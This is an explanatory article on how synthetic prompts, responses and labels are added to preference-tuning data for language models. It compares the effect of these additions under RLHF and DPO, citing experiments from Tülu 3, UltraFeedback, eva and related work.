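# Data augmentation for preference-based fine-tuning of language models, and how its effect varies across alignment algorithms

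## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what can be added to its data?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements that one response to a request is better than another. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example responses. Unlike the examples used in SFT, comparisons also show the model what to avoid. They are often easier to collect as well, because many people can tell which of two answers is better without being able to write the better one.

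*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the method widely known. It describes how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Preference training is now one of several stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised September 2026) places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

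Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, so developers add requests, answers and judgements of which answer is better, all generated by language models, to their datasets. This is called data augmentation, and according to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for one large family of algorithms now consist of synthetic preferences. How much the additions help depends partly on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses those scores to improve the language model. Direct methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model on the comparisons themselves.

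### The route through a reward model

Suppose the prompt (the user's request) is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A says in three plain sentences that sunlight is a mixture of colours and that air scatters the blue part most. Response B gives the physics, with a formula for how scattering depends on wavelength. If an annotator marks A as better, A is called the chosen response and B the rejected response. The prompt, the two responses and the label together form a preference pair.

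RLHF uses this pair to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a score. The record contains a verdict but no scores, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. Under this model the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ is

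$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs in the dataset:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

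The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the scores. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, because the training data determine rewards only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model that users will eventually talk to. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

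The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi$ generates. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could start producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a high score is no evidence of quality. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Suppose β is 0.1, the reward model gives a response 2 points, and the log-ratio is 5, which means the response is about 150 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The response then counts for 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

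Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because generating text involves discrete choices of tokens (words or pieces of words). The classic solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm deducts the KL penalty token by token. A value model estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the response. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected, lowers the probability of those that led to less, and clips each update so that no single batch moves the policy far. It requires four models to be loaded at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO),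 a later algorithm, drops the value model and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

Responses A and B play no part in this second stage. Their whole influence on the policy passes through the reward model.

### The direct route

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and removed the reward model by algebra. For any given reward, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

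$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy, in other words, is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward responses. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left( \log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right).$$

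The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. With two responses to one prompt it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

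Here $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole chosen response. Dividing it by the reference model's probability gives the factor by which training has changed this probability, and the logarithm of that factor is positive if the probability rose and negative if it fell. The second term does the same for the rejected response. β scales the difference between the two terms, σ converts the result into the probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the reference model to reach the same loss, so β still controls how far the policy drifts.

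The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios for the sky record are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +5 for A and −5 for B. The difference is 10, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 1. σ(1) is 0.73, so the loss falls to about 0.31. A separate reward model that scored A one point above B would have the same loss on this record, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

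The gradient of the loss weights each pair by σ of the negated scaled difference. In the example, this weight has dropped from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.27, whereas a pair ordered wrongly by the same amount would have a weight of 0.73. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly therefore have less and less effect as training proceeds. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

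The loss is also 0.31 when the log-ratios are −5 for A and −15 for B, which means the policy has made the good answer about 150 times less likely than before and reduced the bad one's probability even more. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Lambert, who calls it "preference displacement", considers it a possible reason why DPO can trail methods that generate fresh responses during training, but says its exact impact is not well known.

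### Three kinds of addition

A preference pair consists of a prompt, responses and a label, and augmentation can add any of these. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers construct such data, Song (2026) likewise describes each training instance as a prompt, a set of candidate responses and a set of preference signals. The table shows each kind of addition applied to the sky record.

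| Addition | Example | Use in DPO | Use in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty." | None until it has two responses and a label | Ready for policy training; the reward model needs responses and a label |
| Response | Response C, which compares scattered light to bouncing balls | None until a label ranks it against A or B | None until a label ranks it; then it can train the reward model |
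| Label | A verdict that C is better than A | Completes a new pair | Completes a new pair for the reward model |

The synthetic labels generally come from a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses in place of a human annotator. New labels can change the data even when the responses stay the same. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which a model rates other models' answers. When they sorted the answers into chosen and rejected by a single overall rating, the trained model averaged 60.3 across their benchmarks. When they sorted the same answers by the mean of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, it averaged 61.0, a small gain.

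More pairs do not necessarily carry more information. The annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. The same concern applies to synthetic data, where a dozen near-identical variants of a record are easy to produce.

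Unlike augmentation, filtering removes records, such as pairs whose two responses are almost equally good. Pipelines often combine the two. For example, a model writes many candidate responses for each prompt, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps only the best and the worst. Any improvement could then come from the new text or from the selection, and only an experiment that varies one at a time can separate their effects.

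Collecting new human judgements enlarges a dataset with fresh evidence of what people want. A model judge's labels can reflect only the preferences it learned in its own training, along with its errors. Human labels are imperfect too, because they depend considerably on who does the labelling. The trained annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Labelled pairs and unlabelled prompts

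The two routes differ in which prompts they can train on, as the first row of the table shows. DPO can learn only from prompts with a labelled pair, because its loss is computed from a chosen and a rejected response. RLHF needs labelled pairs to train the reward model, which can then score any response the policy generates, so the policy can also train on unlabelled prompts.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts with human rankings, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. DPO could have used only the first set without further labeling.

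For RLHF, then, adding a prompt requires only computing time, provided that the reward model's scores stay accurate on prompts unlike those in its training data. This condition matters because reward models make mistakes even on data similar to their training data. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from four groups of annotators and tested them on a fifth, the models correctly predicted the fifth group's preferences about 70% of the time.

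A developer can turn an unlabelled prompt into a preference pair for DPO by having the policy generate two responses and a judge or reward model choose the better one. Online variants of DPO repeat this throughout training. The process adds responses and labels as well as prompts, and the quality of the resulting data depends on the judge or reward model that labelled it. PPO does something similar continuously inside its training loop.

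This makes it harder to claim that two algorithms received "the same data". Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO identical labelled pairs and took PPO's training prompts from the same datasets, but they point out that PPO still trained on additional responses, which the policy generated during training.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

Responses also differ in where they come from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. Strictly, the term covers only responses from the current policy, as in PPO, which generates new responses after each round of updates. Many researchers also use it for responses from the SFT model that training starts from. These responses match the policy at the first step, but less closely with every update. Off-policy data are responses from other models or from people.

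DPO can use either. Rafailov and colleagues originally outlined a procedure in which the reference model writes both responses and human annotators compare them, so the data start out on-policy in the looser sense. But they recognised that most users would prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses might come from a model the user does not have. For that case, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. Mixtures are also common. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, combined responses from the model in training with responses from a pool of other models, and Lambert describes the result as on-policy only "in a sense".

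The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, which is one reason to expect their source to matter. If the policy almost never writes a rejected response, making that response even less likely changes little in what users see, except through its effect on similar text. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy writes often changes its output more directly. However, if a policy is trained only on its own responses, the data will seldom include an answer much better than those it can already produce.

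### How researchers measure the result

Six evaluations recur in this literature.

- AlpacaEval 2: a judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo and reports how often the model wins; the length-controlled win rate estimates that figure as if both sides wrote answers of equal length.
- Arena-Hard: a judge compares the model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model.
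- MT-Bench: a judge grades answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10.
- IFEval: a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a minimum number of words.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics problems in words, with a known final answer.
- RewardBench: a test for reward models, which counts how often they score the better response in a pair above the worse one.

The first three depend on a judge, which can be biased. Lambert notes that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own, and according to Song's survey, judges also tend to pick whichever response comes first. Length control corrects only the length bias. The risk is greatest when a similar judge also labelled the training data, because the policy may have learned that judge's biases and will score higher for it. Scores on the two kinds of test can move in opposite directions.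 When Ivison and colleagues prolonged PPO training, results on AlpacaEval kept rising while results on IFEval and GSM8K fell.

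## How are new prompts made, and does adding them help?

Language models can easily write new prompts, but it is harder to make those prompts varied. A model given the same instruction thousands of times, such as "write a question that a user might ask", soon repeats a few patterns. Most of the methods below therefore change the model's input at each call. DPO also needs two responses and a preference label for each new prompt, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses and labels.

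### Growing a seed set

*Self-Instruct* (2022) describes the best-known early method. Its developers started a pool with 175 handwritten seed tasks. At each call, the model is given a few tasks from the pool as examples and writes a new one. A program adds the new task to the pool unless its wording overlaps too much with an existing task. The developers expected more varied seed tasks to yield more varied and better new ones. The method was originally used for SFT, so the model also wrote an answer to each task, but preference training can use the prompts alone.

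Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, measured how well such prompts work under DPO. They also tried a variant in which the model reasons before it writes. It lists what two seed prompts from the same category have in common, then plans a new prompt. For every set of prompts, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct generated 64 responses per prompt, and a reward model's length-adjusted scores determined the chosen and rejected responses. Each set supplied 5,000 pairs. The human prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The table gives the average score over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which was 27.1 before this training.

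| Source of the prompts | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| People (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| Self-Instruct with planning | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The filter rates a prompt by the lowest reward among several responses to it, assuming that poor prompts tend to lead to poor responses. For the synthetic sets, the model wrote 32 candidate prompts from the same pair of seeds, and the filter kept the best.

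Plain Self-Instruct prompts performed about as well as human ones before filtering and slightly worse after both were filtered. Planning added 6.5 points before filtering. The fairest comparison with human prompts is probably after filtering, where prompts made with planning scored 54.7 and human prompts 50.7, because the seeds came from WildChat prompts that had already passed a similar filter. With online DPO, filtered synthetic prompts scored 67.1 and unfiltered human prompts 63.1. All these runs replaced one set of prompts with another of the same size, so the results concern the quality of synthetic prompts and don't show whether adding more prompts helps.

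### Rewriting existing prompts

Evol-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues introduced with the WizardLM models in 2023, uses a language model to rewrite existing prompts. An in-depth rewrite makes a prompt more demanding. For example, "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" might become a request to explain why the sky is blue at noon but red at sunset, with an experiment the child can do at home. An in-breadth rewrite produces a new prompt on a different subject, inspired by the old one. Developers can rewrite the resulting prompts again, but after a few rounds the added demands may make a prompt impossible to answer.

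A narrower kind of rewrite adds a checkable constraint, like those in IFEval, to a prompt. Models can also write the constraints. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) includes a template that asks for 50 instructions about the format of a response, each simple enough for a Python function to verify. The template excludes instructions about style, such as speaking in metaphors. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) combined instructions from an older dataset with constraints from IFEval's list to make about 65,500 new prompts for preference training.

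Developers also translate existing prompts into other languages, a form of augmentation that researchers have tested under both DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Personas

To keep GPT-4o from repeating itself, Lambert and colleagues added a short description of a person to each request, drawn from about 250,000 in Persona Hub. A request for a coding problem, for example, might include the description of a machine learning researcher. The method yielded about 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 Python problems and 30,000 prompts with checkable constraints. For the prompts with constraints, the researchers wrote 33 examples by hand to cover the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, and gave GPT-4o one example and one description at a time.

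Prompts that help in SFT evidently do not always help in DPO. When Lambert and colleagues turned these three groups of prompts into preference pairs for DPO, only the constraint prompts improved the benchmark they targeted. The mathematics and coding pairs slightly lowered the average score. At the SFT stage, by contrast, removing all the persona data had cut the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 31.5 to 30.1.

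The way the pairs were built may explain why the constraint prompts did better. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and an answer to the relaxed version became the rejected response to the original, so each rejected response had a known fault. The other set of constraint prompts, built from existing instructions, went through a general-purpose judge, whose judgments poorly predicted whether a response obeyed the constraint. Of more than 66,000 additional pairs of this kind, only about 26,000 had a chosen response that passed the checking program. Adding those 26,000 raised the IFEval score by just one point. IFEval may also overstate how much either set improved instruction following in general, because the training prompts used the same types of constraint as the benchmark.

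### Prompts from a chat template or a document

Magpie, a method from 2024, generates prompts without seeds or personas. Chat models are trained on transcripts in which a special marker opens each user's turn. Magpie gives an aligned model this marker with nothing after it, and the model continues the text by writing a user's request. Random sampling makes the requests varied. The prompts tend to resemble the requests in the model's own training data, and they differ between models. *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average length of 34 tokens for prompts from Llama 3 8B and 134 for those from Llama 3.1 70B.

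Peng and colleagues filtered 30 million web texts down to well-written ones in the humanities and social sciences. For each document, they had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, write a prompt that the document could answer. The prompt specifies the document's genre, length, structure and main content, and a persona adds variety. The model then answers its own prompt, and the pipeline drops the prompt if the answer's content differs too much from the document's. Each remaining prompt has two possible responses, the web document and the model's answer.

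They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 210,000 such pairs and compared it with models trained on up to 210,000 pairs from each of several other datasets. Before DPO, the model averaged 60.7 over 17 benchmarks. UltraFeedback raised the average to 61.4, the three Magpie sets to between 61.7 and 62.0, and SynthQuestions, another set whose prompts derive from web text, to 62.4. The best version of BridgeAlign raised it to 63.1.

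This lead depends on how the responses were chosen and can't be credited to the prompts alone. Peng and colleagues also trained on pairs in which the web document was always the chosen response, and the average was 60.4, below the starting point. When a rubric decided which of the two responses was better, the average was 61.9, about level with Magpie. Only pairs that matched the better response with a deliberately weakened copy of it reached 63.1. All three sets of prompts came from the same procedure, so the choice of responses mattered more than the differences among the rival datasets. The BridgeAlign responses are also about four times as long as Magpie's, which gives the model more text to learn from in each pair.

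### More prompts, or more pairs from the same prompts

Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of the number of prompts more directly, working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. When they enlarged a preference dataset in which every prompt was unique, scores rose on several benchmarks. Their final datasets, large for the time, had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one.

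They then tried enlarging a dataset without adding new prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of its roughly 64,000 prompts, and four responses can form six pairs. Using more of these pairs expanded the data from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then to 383,000, nearly the maximum. Despite the extra training, the model trained on the largest version did about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest. It scored slightly lower on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading comprehension test.

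In a third experiment, Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen during SFT with unseen prompts from the same sources. The unseen prompts did slightly better, and the best mixture combined both kinds. For WildChat, however, adding only the seen prompts gave a better average than adding both kinds, even though adding both provided more unique prompts. The final dataset for the smaller model therefore leaves out about 83,000 unseen WildChat prompts, while the larger model's dataset includes them.

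These effects are small. The averages for the mixtures that Lambert and colleagues list range from 60.5 to 62.3, and at the SFT stage, changing only the random seed moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average by up to 0.3. A lead of a few tenths of a point may not recur in a second run.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a very small experiment on continuing sonnets. Training on 65 pairs from unseen poems raised chrF, a measure of overlap with the real text, by 0.28 over the SFT model. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, the best checkpoint was from before DPO began. These differences are so small that the result is at most consistent with the Tülu 3 finding.

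Additional unique prompts also bring diminishing returns. In Peng and colleagues' main run, most of the improvement came in the first roughly 38,000 of the 210,000 pairs, and performance on writing and emotion perception later declined slightly. Selecting good prompts can matter more than adding new ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic reasoning problems using GRPO with rewards for correct answers. Discarding the problems whose stated answer disagreed with the model's majority vote cut the set from 5,000 to 2,926 and raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 57.2%. Enlarging the filtered set to 10,000 added only 1.5 points.

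Collected prompts may also include test questions. Lambert and colleagues searched for eight-token sequences shared between training prompts and benchmarks, and removed the 11.3% of one public mathematics dataset that overlapped with MATH.

### Why a new prompt may teach more

Redundancy is part of the answer. UltraFeedback derives its labels from ratings of each response, so four ratings determine all six labels. Once the data include every response to a prompt, further pairs add no new judgement. They can also produce conflicting updates. The second-best response is chosen in two of the six pairs and rejected in one, so DPO raises its relative probability in some updates and lowers it in others. The overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they shuffled overlapping pairs into one dataset had a similar cause.

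A new prompt can also help clarify why annotators prefer one answer to another. Suppose they prefer the plain answer about the blue sky to the one with a formula. The policy cannot learn from this prompt alone whether they dislike formulas in general or only think them unsuitable for a ten-year-old. Comparing plain and technical answers to a physics student's prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but adding more such pairs for the original prompt would not.

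This explanation of the benchmark results is a conjecture, since Lambert and colleagues did not test the mechanism. The best support for it comes from experiments that vary the diversity of prompts but not their number. *ALMA* (2024) compares 50,000 randomly sampled prompts with 50,000 selected from across clusters of similar prompts. The second set did better on every alignment benchmark, especially MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. *ALMA* suggests that this is probably because random sampling over-represents common requests and misses rare and complex ones. In an earlier experiment with SFT alone, *LIMA* (2023) found that a 7-billion-parameter model did better when trained on varied Stack Exchange questions than on uniform wikiHow ones, but acknowledged that the two sources may differ in other ways.

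The sonnet study's explanation for the small advantage it found with prompts unseen in SFT is equally tentative. The policy has already learned an answer to each prompt it saw during SFT, so a preference pair on that prompt may largely repeat what the policy has learned.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They kept the total at 48,000 labelled responses and compared 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, and 12,000 with four. They trained with preference ranking optimisation (PRO), which learns from the whole ranking of responses and also imitates the best one. After training, the average reward of LLaMA-7B's answers rose from 55.2 to 55.9 to 57.5 as prompts became fewer and rankings longer. The results for OPT-1.3B, a smaller model, followed the same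 order. With four responses per prompt, doubling the number of prompts to 24,000 raised OPT-1.3B's reward by only 0.7 and did not improve LLaMA-7B's.

The two findings are compatible because Song and colleagues added newly written responses, whereas the UltraFeedback experiment recombined existing ones. The best of four answers also tends to be better than the best of two, which would explain why even plain SFT on the top answer gained from longer rankings. Their experiment is evidence against a general rule of spending the whole budget on prompts, but it didn't test DPO, and the added responses had no human labels. A reward model ranked all the responses, and a related one scored the results, with GPT-4 as a cross-check.

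### Prompts that adapt to the policy

All the generators so far work without regard to what the policy can already do. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, propose a method called eva that divides the work between two roles. A creator selects and rewrites prompts, and a solver, which is the policy in training, learns to answer them. One round with DPO proceeds as follows:

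1. The policy generates several responses $y_i$ to each prompt $x$, and a reward model scores them.
2. Each prompt receives a weight equal to the gap between its best and worst scores, $\max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$.
3. The creator samples prompts in proportion to their weights and rewrites them, by default with Evol-Instruct.
4. The policy answers the resulting prompts, and the best and worst answers to each form a new preference pair.

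The weight is a proxy for regret, which is how much less reward the policy earns than an ideal policy would. The ideal policy is unknown, so the best sampled response takes its place. A wide gap suggests that the policy can answer the prompt well but does not do so reliably. If all the answers score alike, the prompt may be too easy or too hard for the policy to learn much from it.

Ye and colleagues started from gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, and used 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round. They tested four direct methods: DPO, SPPO, SimPO and ORPO. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, where the starting model scored 41.3%.

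| Algorithm | After one round | After a second round with eva | After a second round with new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

Compared with the first round, eva gained 8.5 points with DPO, 3.2 with SPPO, 8.4 with SimPO and 5.5 with ORPO. These figures include the effect of a second round of training. The last column removes that effect by comparing synthetic prompts with new human ones. The gain falls to 0.3 points for DPO and 1.2 for SPPO, but is still 6.1 for SimPO and 3.1 for ORPO. So for DPO, eva's prompts could replace new human prompts at no cost, but they hardly improved on them.

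The method also works during online training, where the creator rewrites prompts batch by batch. With RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 52.6% to 62.4%. Ye and colleagues also report gains for an online version of DPO, and that online eva performed comparably to ordinary training on six times as many human prompts.

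In further runs with DPO, selecting prompts and rewriting them both seem to help. A second round on prompts that the creator had selected but not rewritten reached 55.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 57.5% for rewriting randomly chosen prompts and 60.1% for the full method.

Results on AlpacaEval 2 are much weaker. With DPO, eva raised the plain win rate from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the length-controlled rate only from 55.0% to 55.4%. Much of the gain in plain win rate probably came from longer answers, which may also explain some of the gain on Arena-Hard. Over successive rounds, the prompts also grew more complex and shifted towards mathematics and coding, which suits a benchmark of difficult prompts like Arena-Hard.

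Researchers have not settled which prompts to prioritize. *AIR* (2025), an analysis of preference datasets, found that DPO worked better on prompts whose responses varied less in score. This seems to contradict eva's approach, which favors prompts with a wide gap between the best and worst scores. Ye and colleagues' own results are puzzling too, because weighting prompts by the variance of their scores gave 54.8% on Arena-Hard, worse than choosing at random, even though variance and the gap usually rise together.

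The eva method also depends on the reward model to weight the prompts and label the pairs. Ye and colleagues found larger gains with better reward models in their tests. They kept the reward model fixed throughout training, and they acknowledge that rewritten prompts can drift away from the kind of data it scores reliably.

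## How are new responses generated, labelled and paired?

To turn a prompt into a preference pair, most methods use several models to answer it and a judge to score the answers. Other methods skip the judge and generate one answer meant to be good and another meant to be bad. Another option is to generate no new text and only relabel the existing pairs in a dataset.

### The UltraFeedback pipeline

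*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later datasets. It took about 64,000 prompts from six public datasets and collected answers to each from four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, so the answers differed widely in quality. It also included several sizes of the same model family, because if one family had always written the best answers, a model trained on the data might have learned to imitate that family's style regardless of content.

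GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. It followed a written standard for each score, gave reasons for its ratings, and rated all four answers to a prompt together, which makes the ratings more consistent. In total, there were about 256,000 answers and over a million ratings. In a separate pass, GPT-4 critiqued each answer individually and gave it an overall rating.

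To turn ratings into pairs for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues adopted a rule from Argilla, a data company. They use the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen response and draw the rejected one at random from the answers with lower means. The rest of their pipeline closely follows UltraFeedback, with newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as the judge.

The following invented ratings show the rule at work on the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty."

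| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivers wash salt out of rocks, and the salt stays behind when seawater evaporates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| 2. An accurate account in terms of ion concentrations | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3. A charming story about whales that cry salty tears | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 4. "Because rivers carry salt into it." | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |

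Response 1 is chosen, and the rejected response is drawn at random from the other three, with equal probability. The draw determines what the policy can learn. Response 1 differs from response 2 in suiting a child, from response 3 in being true, and from response 4 in being fuller. From the pair with response 4, however, the policy may learn only that longer answers are preferred. The gap in mean rating is 1.75, 1.5 or 0.5. Always rejecting the lowest-rated response would guarantee the widest gap but show the policy a narrower range of faults. The random draw produces more pairs with close ratings, in which a small rating error is enough to reverse the label.

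Averaging also lets a high score on one aspect offset a low score on another. The false whale story ranks above the accurate answer about ions, and would have been the chosen response if the pool had produced only those two.

The small gain that Ivison and colleagues found from averaging aspect ratings also appeared in Cui and colleagues' reward models. The model trained on aspect ratings agreed with human preferences in 71.0% of cases, averaged over four test sets, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall ratings. Most of the difference came from one test set. Cui and colleagues suggest that judging aspects separately may be more precise, but also point out that GPT-4 gave its overall ratings without seeing the competing answers. Because the two kinds of rating differ in both respects, neither experiment isolates the effect of splitting quality into aspects.

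The choice of judge seems to matter little, at least among strong models. Lambert and colleagues had five judges label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. The benchmark averages ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, reached 57.2.

### The best and worst of several samples

A single model can also supply both responses, as in eva, where the highest- and lowest-scoring of its *n* answers to a prompt form the pair. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, with two samples. Yu and colleagues used 64 samples in their experiments on synthetic prompts.

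Sampling more responses widens the gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two samples, 2.1 for four, 2.8 for eight and 3.5 for sixteen. Each doubling of the number of samples doubles the compute needed for generation but widens the gap by less than the previous doubling.

Part of that gap is scoring error. The top answer out of sixteen is there partly because the reward model overrated it, and the bottom one partly because the reward model underrated it. If the scoring errors are normal too, independent of true quality, and vary as much as quality does, then on average half of the measured gap is error. A larger *n* therefore selects more strongly for whatever the reward model wrongly favours, such as length, which is a reason for the length adjustment that Yu and colleagues applied. Samples from one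 model also tend to share the same mistakes. If all sixteen answers repeat the same false claim, no pair among them can teach the policy to drop it.

### Opposed instructions

*RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) labels pairs without a judge. One model receives two versions of a prompt, which differ only in a short phrase just before its turn to answer. In the harmlessness task, one version asks for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. The answer to the first automatically becomes the chosen response. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the two phrases as alike as possible, so that the answers differ mainly in the intended quality.

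The RLCD paper compares its method with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judges two answers to the same prompt. Two such answers are often about equally good, and a weak judge's labels for them are mostly noise. RLCD makes the answers differ more in quality, so the labels are more reliable, but it loses the close cases, which are instructive.

In the first test, LLaMA-7B generated the data, labelled it in the RLAIF version, and was then trained on the result with PPO. Human raters compared the trained models on a scale from 1 to 8, where 4.5 is a tie. RLCD scored 5.62 for harmlessness against 3.38 for RLAIF, and 5.88 against 3.12 for helpfulness. When LLaMA-30B generated the data, RLCD's lead shrank to 4.71 against 4.29 for harmlessness and 4.51 against 4.49 for helpfulness.

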